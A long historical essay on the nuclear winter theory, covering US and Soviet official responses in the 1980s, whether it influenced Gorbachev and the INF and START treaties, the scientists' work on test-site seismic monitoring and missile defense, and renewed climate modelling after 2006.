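Crops fail well before the ground freezes, but the name "nuclear winter" could reasonably lead people to think that the theory was wrong if the ground did not freeze. In March 1988 the White House science office released the Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. A panel of agricultural scientists had checked the farming half of the SCOPE assessment with newer models of corn and soybean growth. They agreed that even a brief drop of 5 to 15 °C could destroy or severely reduce crops across the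 northern mid-latitudes for at least one season. Later climate models showed cooling in that range or greater.

The panel's results also show why moderate cooling does so much damage. A short spell of near-freezing weather can ruin a crop if it comes while the plants are reproducing. Cooler weather slows growth, so the plants are still immature when the autumn frosts arrive, even if the frosts come at the usual time. Even on a normal day, most crops get less light than they could use, so dimmer sunlight cuts the yield further.

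The panel took the temperatures from the SCOPE report's first volume as given and had to run the crop models under conditions in which no one had tested them. Its findings were therefore evidence about how cooling would affect food, not about how much cooling there would be. The panel also thought SCOPE had paid too little attention to the destruction of dams, fuel supplies, transport and markets, which could bring farm output in the warring countries close to zero without any change in the climate. Cooling might therefore add less to the disaster in those countries than people supposed. It mattered more for countries that had not been bombed, where farms and roads would still be working.

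William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, wrote in the letter accompanying the study that the panel had found the methods sound, but that this finding was not an endorsement of SCOPE's conclusions. He added that scientists now acknowledged that the climate data were faulty and had modified them. Two months later, the United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988) was much firmer. In a passage that MacCracken quotes, it says the evidence is "now conclusive" that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the global environment.

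The critics were right about some things. By 1988 MacCracken wrote that the estimates no longer included human extinction, though a majority of the world's people might still face starvation. Sagan's claim that a first strike on missile silos would be suicidal even without retaliation had also weakened. That claim depended on fires around military targets. Small and Bush, two researchers working for the Pentagon, had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, allowing for the vegetation and each month's average weather. The Department of Defense reported that they found about 30 times less smoke than TTAPS had estimated for July and almost 300 times less for January. Nobody had yet explained so large a difference, but even with a much smaller correction, a strike on silos would produce far less smoke than Sagan's threshold required.

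### What the Pentagon concluded

Reagan discussed nuclear winter in an interview on February 11, 1985. In a clip included in a Retro Report film, he said that "a great many reputable scientists" thought a nuclear war would end in no victory. He recalled the nineteenth-century eruption that brought snow in summer, and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. The National Security Archive also quotes him calling nuclear winter "theoretically possible". But in the same interview, published by the Reagan Library (1985), he said that the Soviet Union had long been ahead militarily and that the United States had fewer warheads than in 1967. He evidently took the danger seriously but did not conclude that his country had too many weapons.

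The Pentagon's report reached Congress about three weeks later. In it, the Pentagon accepted that a major attack could cool the northern mid-latitudes, but did not use the term "nuclear winter" for its own view. It stressed the uncertainty, citing a scientific advisory panel which held that the evidence was as consistent with no lasting effect as with months of frost. NBC News announced that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. In the same broadcast, Representative Timothy Wirth said the country should therefore build fewer weapons.

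The Defense Department drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if nuclear war might be even worse than people had thought, preventing it mattered even more, and it believed that a strong arsenal prevented war. Some people had suggested that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter a Soviet attack, so the United States could relax. The department replied that it could not know what Soviet leaders believed about the climate, how they would act in a crisis, or whether they would expect every kind of attack to cause severe cooling. This was a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted to rely on nuclear winter alone, but it does not show that the existing arsenal was the right size, since a much smaller one might deter just as well.

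The department then argued for newer weapons. A more accurate warhead can destroy its target with a smaller explosion, which sets fire to a smaller area. The department wrote that in about 20 years the number of American warheads had fallen by some 30% and their total yield by nearly three-quarters. It was retiring the Titan missile, which carried an especially large warhead, and it thought that burrowing warheads and highly accurate, maneuverable ones might reduce fires further. It argued that a freeze on new weapons, which many peace campaigners wanted, would stop this progress. It also claimed that American strategy did not target civilians, and it objected to studies that assumed attacks on cities.

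This last claim was less reassuring than it sounded, because cities could burn even if they were not the intended targets. MacCracken thought an all-out attack on military and industrial targets could plausibly cause 2,000 explosions over urban areas. Lower yields also do not necessarily mean less smoke, as the TTAPS 100-megaton case had shown.

Missile defense was the department's third answer. In 1983 Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on destroying missiles in flight, which critics called "Star Wars". The department claimed that even a single layer of defense might reduce the climatic effects more than any arms cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon, because a warhead destroyed on its way to a city starts no fire there. Critics expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. The department answered that Soviet warheads had increased fourfold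 since the two countries agreed in 1972 to limit their defenses, so leaving the United States open to attack had not brought restraint. But that buildup happened without a defense to overcome, and the Soviet Union might have built even more if it had faced one.

The Reagan administration favored arms cuts and had proposed reducing each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000. That would still have left each country with more than twice the upper limit of Sagan's range of 500 to 2,000. The department acknowledged that the reductions achievable in the near term would do little to lessen the effects of a war in which both sides used most of their weapons. Sagan would have agreed, and he saw this as a reason for much deeper cuts.

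The department acknowledged that it had adopted all these policies before anyone was studying smoke, which suggests that the finding mostly gave it new reasons for what it was already doing. It also handled uncertainty unevenly. It considered the science too weak to justify any new measures. For example, it said that exploding bombs lower to reduce fires might do more harm by increasing fallout. But it counted a possible reduction in smoke as a benefit of programs it already wanted.

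### What American planners studied and what they changed

The Defense Nuclear Agency had been taking the possibility seriously in private. A chart from its February 1984 briefing, published by the National Security Archive, lists "atmospheric trauma" among the global effects of nuclear war. The Defense Department's spending on the subject rose from $400,000 in fiscal 1983 to $1.5 million in 1985, with $2.5 million planned for 1986. Total federal spending on the subject was about $5.5 million in 1986, according to the General Accounting Office.

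The agency also paid the consulting firm Palomar to study what nuclear winter would mean for strategy. The firm delivered a 73-page report in the summer of 1985, which the Los Angeles Times summarized in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The report was not official policy. Some of its conclusions were encouraging. Leaders might be less willing to strike first if nuclear winter could wipe out any military gain, and single small warheads might be more useful than the ten-warhead American MX missile. A threat to use the Soviet Union's own ten-warhead missiles might no longer be believable.

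Others were alarming. Destroying an enemy's command centers takes far fewer warheads than destroying its missiles, so an attacker worried about smoke might prefer to kill the leadership. American threats of limited nuclear strikes might lose their force if such strikes could endanger the United States even when no bombs landed there. Palomar also thought missile defense might prevent fires by stopping warheads, but smoke and dust could blind its sensors, and a country that survived an attack might retaliate massively and cause a nuclear winter. If only an enormous war could produce severe cooling, planners could largely ignore the cooling because the immediate destruction would be so great.

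Civil defense would need much more extensive changes. Palomar thought survivors would need shelter, food and fuel for months, whereas existing plans assumed days or weeks. Moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily help them in the long run. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense* (1988) was less pessimistic. It found that the main danger was to food production and that both superpowers always had at least a year's reserves, though distributing them after a war would be extremely difficult. The agency responsible for civil defense told the Pentagon that changing its policies would be impractical until scientists knew more.

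Very little of this affected war planning. Palomar found that American planners did not consider how much smoke or dust an attack on a given target would produce. An official on the staff of the Joint Chiefs told the General Accounting Office much the same. Planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast, and the Joint Chiefs' staff had neither issued nor planned any new guidance. An official in the White House science office expected it to take four or five years before anyone could assess what the theory meant for policy. The office also complained that the auditors were giving the theory too much credibility merely by discussing its implications. Congress was dissatisfied with the Pentagon's first report and ordered a second by March 1986.

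### What Soviet leaders may have believed

American intelligence had even less evidence of how Moscow had responded. In a December 1984 assessment, the CIA judged that senior Soviet leaders probably knew about nuclear winter. Velikhov, who ran the Soviet research effort, claimed to have personally briefed the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and Nikolai Ogarkov, who had recently headed the General Staff. Velikhov had good reason to emphasize his access. The CIA did not know what the three men thought of the idea. It had seen no significant interest from the Soviet military and no contact between the scientists and the centers that designed nuclear weapons, though it expected military planners to start secret studies of their own.

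The CIA did not expect the research alone to change Soviet weapons policy, because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no response to it in American weapons programs. Three months later the Defense Department complained that if the issue mattered to Soviet policy, Moscow was hiding the fact. Leaders in both capitals had much the same scientific information, as the CIA pointed out, but each government could look at the other's unchanged programs and doubt that its rival took the warning seriously.

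Soviet military doctrine gave Moscow another reason to doubt nuclear winter. According to the CIA, Soviet plans emphasized striking first and massively if war seemed certain. If nuclear winter was real, such an attack would be suicidal. Smaller strikes were the obvious alternative, but Soviet strategists seemed highly skeptical that a nuclear war could stay limited. The agency expected them to demand a standard of proof that the theory could probably never meet.

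The Soviet Union also had more to fear from the cooling. Prevailing winds would bring smoke from America and Europe to Soviet territory before smoke from Soviet cities reached America. Soviet farms were farther north, more concentrated and less varied than American ones. This unequal danger might have made Moscow more cautious than Washington, but it could also have tempted American planners to see it as an advantage.

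The CIA considered how Soviet leaders might respond if they became convinced that nuclear winter was real. They might switch to smaller, more accurate warheads, choose targets less likely to burn, or replace some nuclear warheads with conventional ones. They might also put more effort into conventional forces, genetically engineered biological weapons and beam weapons. Only some of these changes would have made the world safer. The agency suggested watching Soviet food stockpiles, because officials who believed in nuclear winter would have to plan for about a year of survival, rather than the roughly 30 days needed for fallout alone. This was a good test because storing a year's food is expensive and would do little for propaganda abroad.

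### One finding and opposite policies

By 1985 the Pentagon, Soviet spokesmen and Sagan had all said publicly that a nuclear war might severely disrupt the climate, but they disagreed about nearly everything that should be done in response.

| Question | Pentagon | Soviet spokesmen | Sagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons | More accurate ones would start fewer fires | The United States needs none | Burrowing warheads would be ideal for a first strike |
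| Missile defense | It would stop warheads before they start fires | No defense against nuclear attack is effective | A "Maginot Line in the sky" |
| Arms cuts | About a third of ballistic missile warheads | The American arsenal is already too large | Cut both arsenals to a small percentage of their size |

The calculations described what would happen after a nuclear war began, but the main disagreement was about what makes such a war likely. People who believed that strength prevents war wanted a stronger deterrent, while those who thought the arms race was making war more likely wanted to end the race. Temperature estimates could not settle this disagreement, although a reliable threshold for nuclear winter would have strongly supported cutting arsenals below it.

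Moscow warned that even 100 megatons could bring catastrophe, but the CIA reported that Moscow opposed deep cuts in strategic forces and expected it to keep protecting its heaviest missiles. The Soviet domestic press did not discuss this contradiction. American officials could easily conclude that the warnings were meant for Western voters. The Defense Nuclear Agency paid for a study of this issue, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985). The Pentagon's report to Congress went further, claiming that it was hard to tell Soviet scientists from propagandists on nuclear winter. That was unfair to Golitsyn and others, but public exaggeration by Velikhov and Moiseyev had made the charge believable.

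Soviet officials also had reason to be suspicious, because the Pentagon was citing a common danger to support American missile defense, which Velikhov was campaigning against. Romero had feared in 1984 that the political atmosphere would hinder sober thinking about what the theory meant for policy. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, argues that politics also seems to have affected the science, influencing how much attention the subject received, some of the assumptions in the models, and the criticisms of them.

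A joint assessment by the two governments might have helped. The Defense Department wrote that all the nuclear powers should share a common understanding of the effects, and blamed Moscow for the lack of one. But when Sagan proposed a joint American and Soviet research team, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, rejected the idea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, he did so on the grounds that Soviet scientists taint their findings with politics. Congress, however, urged the president in a law covering fiscal 1986 and 1987 to propose a joint study at the arms talks, with shared data and joint research, and to bring in Britain, France and China later. The provision expressed only the opinion of Congress and did not bind the president.

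## Whether nuclear winter contributed to the arms reductions of 1987–1991

At the end of 1985, neither government had visibly changed its nuclear forces because of nuclear winter. Two years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all 2,611 of the two countries' land-based nuclear missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers (von Hippel, 2013, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*). START I, signed in July 1991, was meant to cut deployed long-range warheads by about half. Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985 and made most of the concessions, so whether nuclear winter contributed to the reductions depends largely on whether it helped persuade him.

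### What Gorbachev said about nuclear winter

In September 2000, Gorbachev told an interviewer that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". This is the most direct testimony that the theory had an effect, and it comes from the man who made the decisions. The setting weakens it slightly. According to Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, he had been out of office for almost nine years and was running an environmental organization, and the interviewer had asked him to compare the nuclear danger with the environmental one.

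Seven months later, in PBS's *Mikhail Gorbachev*, Gorbachev gave a long answer to a question about what had been wrong with the Soviet economy. He talked about the lack of freedom, a country that could launch satellites but had no toothpaste, and arsenals that could destroy mankind a thousand times over, but he didn't mention nuclear winter. The omission proves little because the question was about economics, but the reasons he gave clearly depended on what people asked him.

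In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Zubok quotes a 1994 interview in which Gorbachev said he had felt no drama when he took control of the Soviet arsenal, because he already understood its power. Gorbachev said that a thousandth of it could destroy every living thing, and that he "knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'"

All of this is hindsight, but one record dates from before Gorbachev came to power. On December 16, 1984, he visited British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher at Chequers, her country residence. According to the British account of their talk (National Security Archive, 1984), Gorbachev showed Thatcher a full-page diagram from *The New York Times* that compared the three million tons of explosives used in the Second World War with the 15 billion tons in the superpowers' arsenals. He said a fraction of those arsenals would bring about a nuclear winter, so he agreed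 with her that there were far more nuclear weapons than necessary. Thatcher wasn't sure how relevant nuclear winter was, given the destruction and death that would come first. She thought nuclear weapons prevented war but could do so at a far lower level.

When Britain released the papers in 2014, Murray (2014) reported for Reuters in *Gorby versus Thatcher* that Gorbachev had spent more than three hours describing the horrors of a nuclear winter. But in the British record, Gorbachev and Thatcher each spent one sentence on the subject. Gorbachev then moved on to the risk of accidents, American missile defense and trade.

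The Chequers record shows that Gorbachev knew the theory and had drawn Sagan's conclusion from it before he had the power to act on it, but not that the theory had changed his mind. He was trying to win over a Western leader, and Soviet spokesmen were then using nuclear winter for that purpose worldwide. He may well have picked up the argument from Yevgeny Velikhov, who ran the Soviet research on the subject. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), the Communist Party's leadership had invited Velikhov to go with Gorbachev to Britain.

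### What the stockpile figures show

Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, argue that the theory helped to end the arms race. They quote Gorbachev's remark from 2000. They also argue that the Soviet collapse cannot have ended the race, because the number of warheads was already falling when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Robock and other colleagues made the same argument in 2007, and also said that the collapse did not change the rate of decline. Sovietologist (2008) quotes and attacks the 2007 passage in *Did Nuclear Winter End the Arms Race?*

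The American figures below are official counts that the Defense Department published in 2010, with those from 1950 on rounded to the nearest hundred. Russia has never published its own counts, so the Soviet figures are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who revised some of them over the years.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
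| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,000 |
| 1983 | 23,300 | 36,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000–45,000 |
| 1991 | 19,000 | 29,000–35,000 |

In 1983 the two countries had nearly 60,000 warheads between them, more than the 50,000 or so that Sagan assumed. The American stockpile had peaked in 1967 and had already shrunk by a quarter when the TTAPS study came out. It then stayed nearly level, growing by a few hundred warheads between 1983 and 1987, when the debate about nuclear winter was at its height. The world total peaked around 1986 because the Soviet stockpile did, so the argument from timing depends on Soviet policy.

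Robock and colleagues are right that nuclear arsenals began to shrink before the Soviet collapse, but this rules out only the collapse as a rival explanation. Gorbachev's rise to power, his plans for reform, the Chernobyl accident and his meetings with Reagan all fall between 1985 and 1987, and the timing of the peak in arsenals fits any of them as well as it fits nuclear winter.

The claim about the slope does not hold for the United States. Its stockpile fell by about 700 warheads a year from 1987 to 1990, then by 5,300 in the twelve months after September 1991. That autumn, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev decided to eliminate most of their battlefield nuclear weapons, and von Hippel attributes the steeper drop mainly to those decisions.

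A blogger on Soviet affairs, writing as Sovietologist, had never seen evidence that nuclear winter influenced Soviet nuclear strategy or heard a historian of the Soviet Union argue that it did. Scientists had warned since the 1940s that nuclear war would be a disaster, and the blogger questioned why governments would listen this time. Six years later, Britain released the Chequers record, which partly answers the objection by showing that the future Soviet leader cited the theory to Thatcher. But citing the theory is not evidence that it changed Soviet war plans, so the objection still stands on that point.

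Nuclear winter had a more visible effect on public debate. Congress held at least four sets of hearings on it between July 1984 and October 1985, and Soviet newspapers were still covering it in the summer of 1985. This attention could have influenced policy indirectly by making large arsenals harder to defend in public. But the results in Congress were modest, and Soviet newspapers printed what suited the government.

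### Summit and Politburo records

Gorbachev and Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985. The Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026) includes the American record of their first private talk, which lasted an hour. Gorbachev spoke of the fear of mutual destruction and of young people who wondered whether they would live. At the end he passed on a confidential warning from the Soviet Academy of Sciences that there was a two-thirds chance of a magnitude 7 or 7.5 earthquake in the area of California and Nevada within three years. He offered to have Soviet scientists share the unpublished details. He was evidently willing to bring his scientists' findings to Reagan, but he did not mention nuclear winter in that talk.

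At Geneva the two leaders declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". One of Reagan's advisers took this for a major reversal of Soviet policy, but according to Zubok, the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, had agreed on the point since the 1970s. If so, Soviet leaders did not need a climate model to conclude that a nuclear war would have no winner. The nuclear winter theory's distinctive claim was that an attack could ruin the attacker even without retaliation.

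Gorbachev made a very similar argument to former president Richard Nixon in Moscow in July 1986. According to Zubok, he told Nixon that a country gains nothing by arming itself against a weaker one, because the weaker side could explode all its bombs on its own territory, which would be suicide for it and "a slow killing for the adversary". Either smoke or fallout could have this effect. Zubok connects the remark with Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded less than three months earlier, and fallout was the more obvious thought that summer.

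At their second summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed over missile defense. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) gives the working notes of the discussion in Moscow two days later, in which nobody mentioned nuclear winter. Gorbachev told his colleagues that an agreement would have helped the country's social and economic development, "and this is the main thing". He accused the Americans of trying to exhaust the Soviet Union through the arms race.

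By the time of this meeting, the Soviet leadership seems to have stopped thinking of nuclear winter even as a talking point. It had been a favorite theme of Soviet propaganda two years earlier, yet it doesn't appear in the minutes, although the Politburo spent much of the meeting on how to win over foreign opinion and speaker after speaker called for more aggressive propaganda against the American program. Its absence doesn't show that the leaders disbelieved it, since an idea that everyone accepts may go unmentioned.

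### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Scientists could also influence policy by advising Gorbachev directly, whatever he thought of their climate models. Velikhov was a fusion physicist and an expert on powerful lasers. In the late 1970s, long before Reagan proposed missile defense, the Soviet designer Vladimir Chelomey wanted to put interceptors into orbit. Velikhov told Spencer in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* that he reviewed the idea, found many flaws in it and helped to stop it in 1979. In the early 1980s he met American scientists regularly through a joint committee of the Soviet and American academies and through the Vatican's academy of sciences.

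After Reagan's missile defense speech in March 1983, Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defense of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. Its other leaders were Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin, and Sergei Kapitza, who presented a popular television program on science. In the late 1960s, American physicists had persuaded Soviet ones that missile defenses were futile and would speed up the arms race. The committee's leaders now wrote to American colleagues to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds.

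The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not. Its chairman, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went to Moscow that November and began years of joint work with the committee. The Americans hoped that their new colleagues had influence, but they learned only after Gorbachev took power that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising him, as von Hippel recalls in *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019).

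Nuclear winter and arms control brought together many of the same people. Kapitza, speaking from Moscow, commented on the climate findings for American television in the autumn of 1983. But contacts between the two sides had begun before the TTAPS results were announced, and the committee wrote to the Americans because of missile defense. In his 2013 history of the group, von Hippel describes the interest in nuclear winter but does not credit it with any of the group's later achievements.

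### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

Gorbachev's first initiative on nuclear weapons was a halt to underground tests. He announced it in July 1985, to start on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and extended it several times. The Reagan administration refused to join because it wanted to test warheads for new missiles and for the X-ray lasers that Edward Teller was promoting as a missile defense. Officials also said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating by conducting small ones.

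Velikhov met von Hippel in Copenhagen that October and suggested that a private group could check, although the Soviet government had always resisted foreign inspectors. Von Hippel found three interested groups and took their representatives to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. One was an international association of members of parliament that would act only if the United States joined the halt. Another candidate worked for the US Geological Survey, which needed the Reagan administration's permission. The third was the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization. One of its physicists, Thomas Cochran, brought a plan for seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov consulted his colleagues and the government over a weekend, then signed an agreement.

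The council raised a million dollars, and university seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their instruments on July 9, before the Politburo had approved the project. Their first station stood on granite about 200 kilometers from the Semipalatinsk test site. Several Politburo members and the military objected, and some officers considered it treason to let foreigners so close. According to von Hippel, Gorbachev suggested after the meeting that they had better not proceed, and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." In Velikhov's own account, he asked Gorbachev what to do and got an answer vague enough to let him carry on.

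That month, von Hippel showed Gorbachev why a small test would be hard to hide behind an earthquake. On September 14, 1979, instruments in Norway had recorded an earthquake near the Aleutian Islands and, at the same time, a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometers away. The earthquake drowned out the explosion at about 1 to 3 cycles per second, but it was faint at about 3 to 5 cycles per second, where the explosion stood out clearly. The Geneva experts had designed their worldwide network in 1958 to detect explosions ten times as large.

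Soviet seismologists had to wait two years to work in Nevada. The two teams then set off chemical explosions near both test sites and compared the signals. Velikhov says vibrations fade about twice as much in the loose ground of Nevada as in the hard rock of Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size. Velikhov believed this explained why American officials thought Soviet tests were breaking the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had agreed on in 1974.

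People from both countries took and published the measurements together, unlike in the seismic dispute of 1959. This comes closer to independent confirmation than anything in the nuclear winter research, since neither side had to rely on the other's data.

The political results came slowly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but it took six more years to win over the Senate. Gorbachev let Soviet testing resume in February 1987. The United States held its last test in September 1992, just before Congress imposed a moratorium. The seismic stations therefore contributed mainly to a test ban, which was separate from the treaties of 1987 and 1991.

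They may also have made Soviet leaders more used to foreign inspectors. In September 1986, at talks in Stockholm on conventional forces, the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory for the first time in an arms agreement. Zubok considers this essential to carrying out the INF Treaty later, which fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of that treaty. The seismologists had arrived two months before the Stockholm agreement, but Zubok credits the Soviet decision to accept inspections to Gorbachev's determination after Chernobyl.

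Velikhov and Cochran later opened other secret places to visitors. In 1987 they took members of Congress to a large radar in Siberia that the Pentagon suspected was part of a missile defense. The visitors concluded that it could only give early warning, though its location still broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and the Soviet Union later tore it down. In 1989 Soviet scientists flew a neutron detector past a cruiser in the Black Sea and detected a single nuclear warhead from 30 meters away. American negotiators had argued that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles on ships from ordinary ones. START I still left these missiles out, but each country agreed in a separate political commitment to deploy no more than 880 of them.

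### How Gorbachev stopped worrying about Star Wars

Missile defense was the biggest obstacle to an agreement until 1987, and the scientists' influence is easiest to trace on this issue. Velikhov led a classified Soviet review of Reagan's program in 1983. The following year, Sagdeev and Kokoshin published a study that recommended an "asymmetric response". They argued that the Soviet Union should not build its own defense, because decoys and other countermeasures would defeat the American one for much less money. Soviet designers estimated that their options would cost about a tenth of what the Americans would spend.

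Gorbachev accepted part of this advice. He called space defenses "sheer fantasy" in 1985, and over the next two years he phased out most of the Soviet programs he had inherited. But he still feared the American program. At Reykjavik he offered to cut long-range missiles and remove medium-range missiles from Europe only as a package, on condition that Reagan confine missile defense to the laboratory. Reagan refused. The Politburo in Moscow congratulated Gorbachev on the package, but Zubok thinks the summit would have succeeded if Gorbachev had offered to deal with the medium-range missiles separately.

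Within five months Gorbachev had stopped insisting that arms cuts depend on limits to Star Wars. In December 1986 he let Andrei Sakharov return to Moscow from almost seven years of internal exile. In February 1987 Sakharov told an international forum of scientists that Star Wars would collapse under its own weight and that the Soviet Union should not let it block deep arms cuts. He had rehearsed the argument in his apartment with von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists. The KGB was listening and sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it, mostly facts about the balance of forces. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, also urged him in a memorandum that month to separate the two issues.

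Gorbachev did so, and the INF Treaty was ready by the end of the year. Scientists cannot take all the credit, because Congress had meanwhile restricted the American program to research, which made it look less threatening, and Velikhov admits that he had not pressed Gorbachev to ignore it. Von Hippel and his colleagues were also describing their own successes, although he acknowledges that Soviet reformers used him to lend foreign support to their proposals. Still, one can trace the argument from the scientists' studies to a memorandum and then to a change in the Soviet negotiating position, but there is no comparable record for nuclear winter.

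### Other reasons for the treaties

The arms race hindered Gorbachev's plans to reform the Soviet Union. Before Reykjavik he warned that a new round would be beyond the country's capabilities, "and we will lose it". The history *Geneva to Moscow* says the cost of the race was bankrupting vital parts of the economy. Zubok doubts that money was Gorbachev's main reason for seeking arms reductions, because the budget came under severe pressure only at the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. Zubok gives more weight to Gorbachev's reform program and to his idealism, which made him want to abolish nuclear weapons. The two accounts are compatible if Gorbachev was trying to prevent an economic crisis that had not fully arrived.

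Some Soviet reasons were purely military. The American Pershing missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and in the summer of 1986 a group of Soviet military experts proposed trading Soviet medium-range missiles for them. In January 1986 Gorbachev had announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, which Zubok traces to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. After Reykjavik, American intelligence officials wrote in a paper attached to the *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates* that Gorbachev's proposals were mainly meant to stop Reagan's missile defense program and deflect the administration from its wider arms buildup. Success would, in their view, make it easier for the Soviet Union to modernize its economy while remaining a superpower.

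The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave Soviet leaders direct experience of a nuclear disaster. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), written by Gorbachev's assistant, records Gorbachev's complaint in July that nothing had been ready, from civil defense to instruments for measuring radiation doses. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". The test halt and the abolition plan came before the accident, so it cannot have started the new policy. But it probably did more than any climate model to make Soviet leaders imagine a nuclear war, since they had to send in troops and resettle people from contaminated land.

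Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons also predated the TTAPS results. He spoke of making them "impotent and obsolete" in March 1983, seven months before the group announced its findings. At Reykjavik, without consulting his allies or the Pentagon, he suggested abolishing them by 1996. The INF Treaty's basic terms came from an American proposal that Zubok dates to 1982, so nuclear winter can at most explain why Gorbachev eventually accepted them.

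The peace movement was already at its height before 1983. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Von Hippel believes the movement impressed Gorbachev because it showed him that arms manufacturers and generals did not entirely control American policy and that negotiations might succeed. Nuclear winter gave campaigners a new argument, but they already had plenty of support.

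### How much nuclear winter contributed

On the first of the five questions, both governments accepted that a nuclear war might severely disrupt the climate, though they did not agree on how severely. There is much less evidence that each knew the other accepted this risk. Gorbachev raised the subject with Thatcher, who saw Reagan within days, but she had doubted its relevance. Three months later, the Pentagon was still saying that it could not tell what Soviet leaders thought.

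Almost no known records show leaders using the finding when they made decisions. The Chequers conversation took place before Gorbachev had the power to decide anything, and in his later, general testimony he never said which decision the theory had changed. More records may come to light, since the Geneva conversation and the Politburo session were only two of many meetings.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not act as the nuclear winter finding implied they should. Sagan had called for arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter, with an upper limit of about 2,000 warheads. In 1991 the two countries still had around 50,000. The INF Treaty did not require them to destroy the warheads from the missiles it eliminated, because the Reagan administration thought verifying this would be too intrusive. START I left each side with thousands of long-range warheads. The treaties dealt with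 the weapons that most worried generals and negotiators, and neither limited attacks on cities, which would be the main source of smoke.

Other causes would very probably have produced both treaties anyway. Gorbachev needed calmer relations with the United States for his reforms, Soviet officers wanted the Pershings gone, and Reagan was willing to deal. The CIA was therefore probably right to judge in 1984 that nuclear winter research alone would not bring major Soviet cuts.

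Nuclear winter most likely contributed a little, by strengthening Gorbachev's existing belief that the arsenals were absurdly large. It probably did not determine the timing or the terms of either treaty. The scientists who promoted it had a larger effect through their other work. They helped persuade Gorbachev to stop making disarmament depend on missile defense, which removed the main obstacle to the INF Treaty, and they showed that foreigners could monitor a Soviet test site without causing a disaster. Both efforts succeeded because Gorbachev was already looking for a way to end the arms race.

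## Nuclear winter research and nuclear rivalry since 2006

For almost two decades after the Cold War, few scientists worked on nuclear winter, because arsenals were shrinking and a war between the superpowers seemed unlikely. Research picked up in 2007. By then India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, and computers could simulate the climate for ten years after a war. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led much of the new work. His colleagues included Brian Toon and Richard Turco, two of the TTAPS group, and Georgiy Stenchikov, who had helped run the first Soviet simulation. Climate models have improved greatly since then, while relations between the nuclear powers have become much worse, so this period is another test of whether better evidence restrains rivals.

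### Smoke that lifts itself

The American models of 1985 had already shown smoke rising as sunlight heated it, but they could not track it over several years. The model that Robock's team used in 2007 extended to an altitude of 80 kilometers and included a full ocean. The team released soot into the model's upper troposphere. Robock reports in *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict* that within a week of a simulated small war, rain had removed some of the smoke from the troposphere and the rest had risen far into the stratosphere, where rain could not reach it.

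In these simulations the soot took roughly five years to fall to 37% of its starting amount. If *m*₀ is the mass at the start, the mass left after *t* years is about

*m* = *m*₀ × exp(−*t*/5)

Volcanic haze mostly reflects sunlight, so it does not heat up and rise as soot does, and the amount in the atmosphere takes only about one year to fall by the same proportion. After five years, more than a third of the soot would remain, but less than 1% of the volcanic haze.

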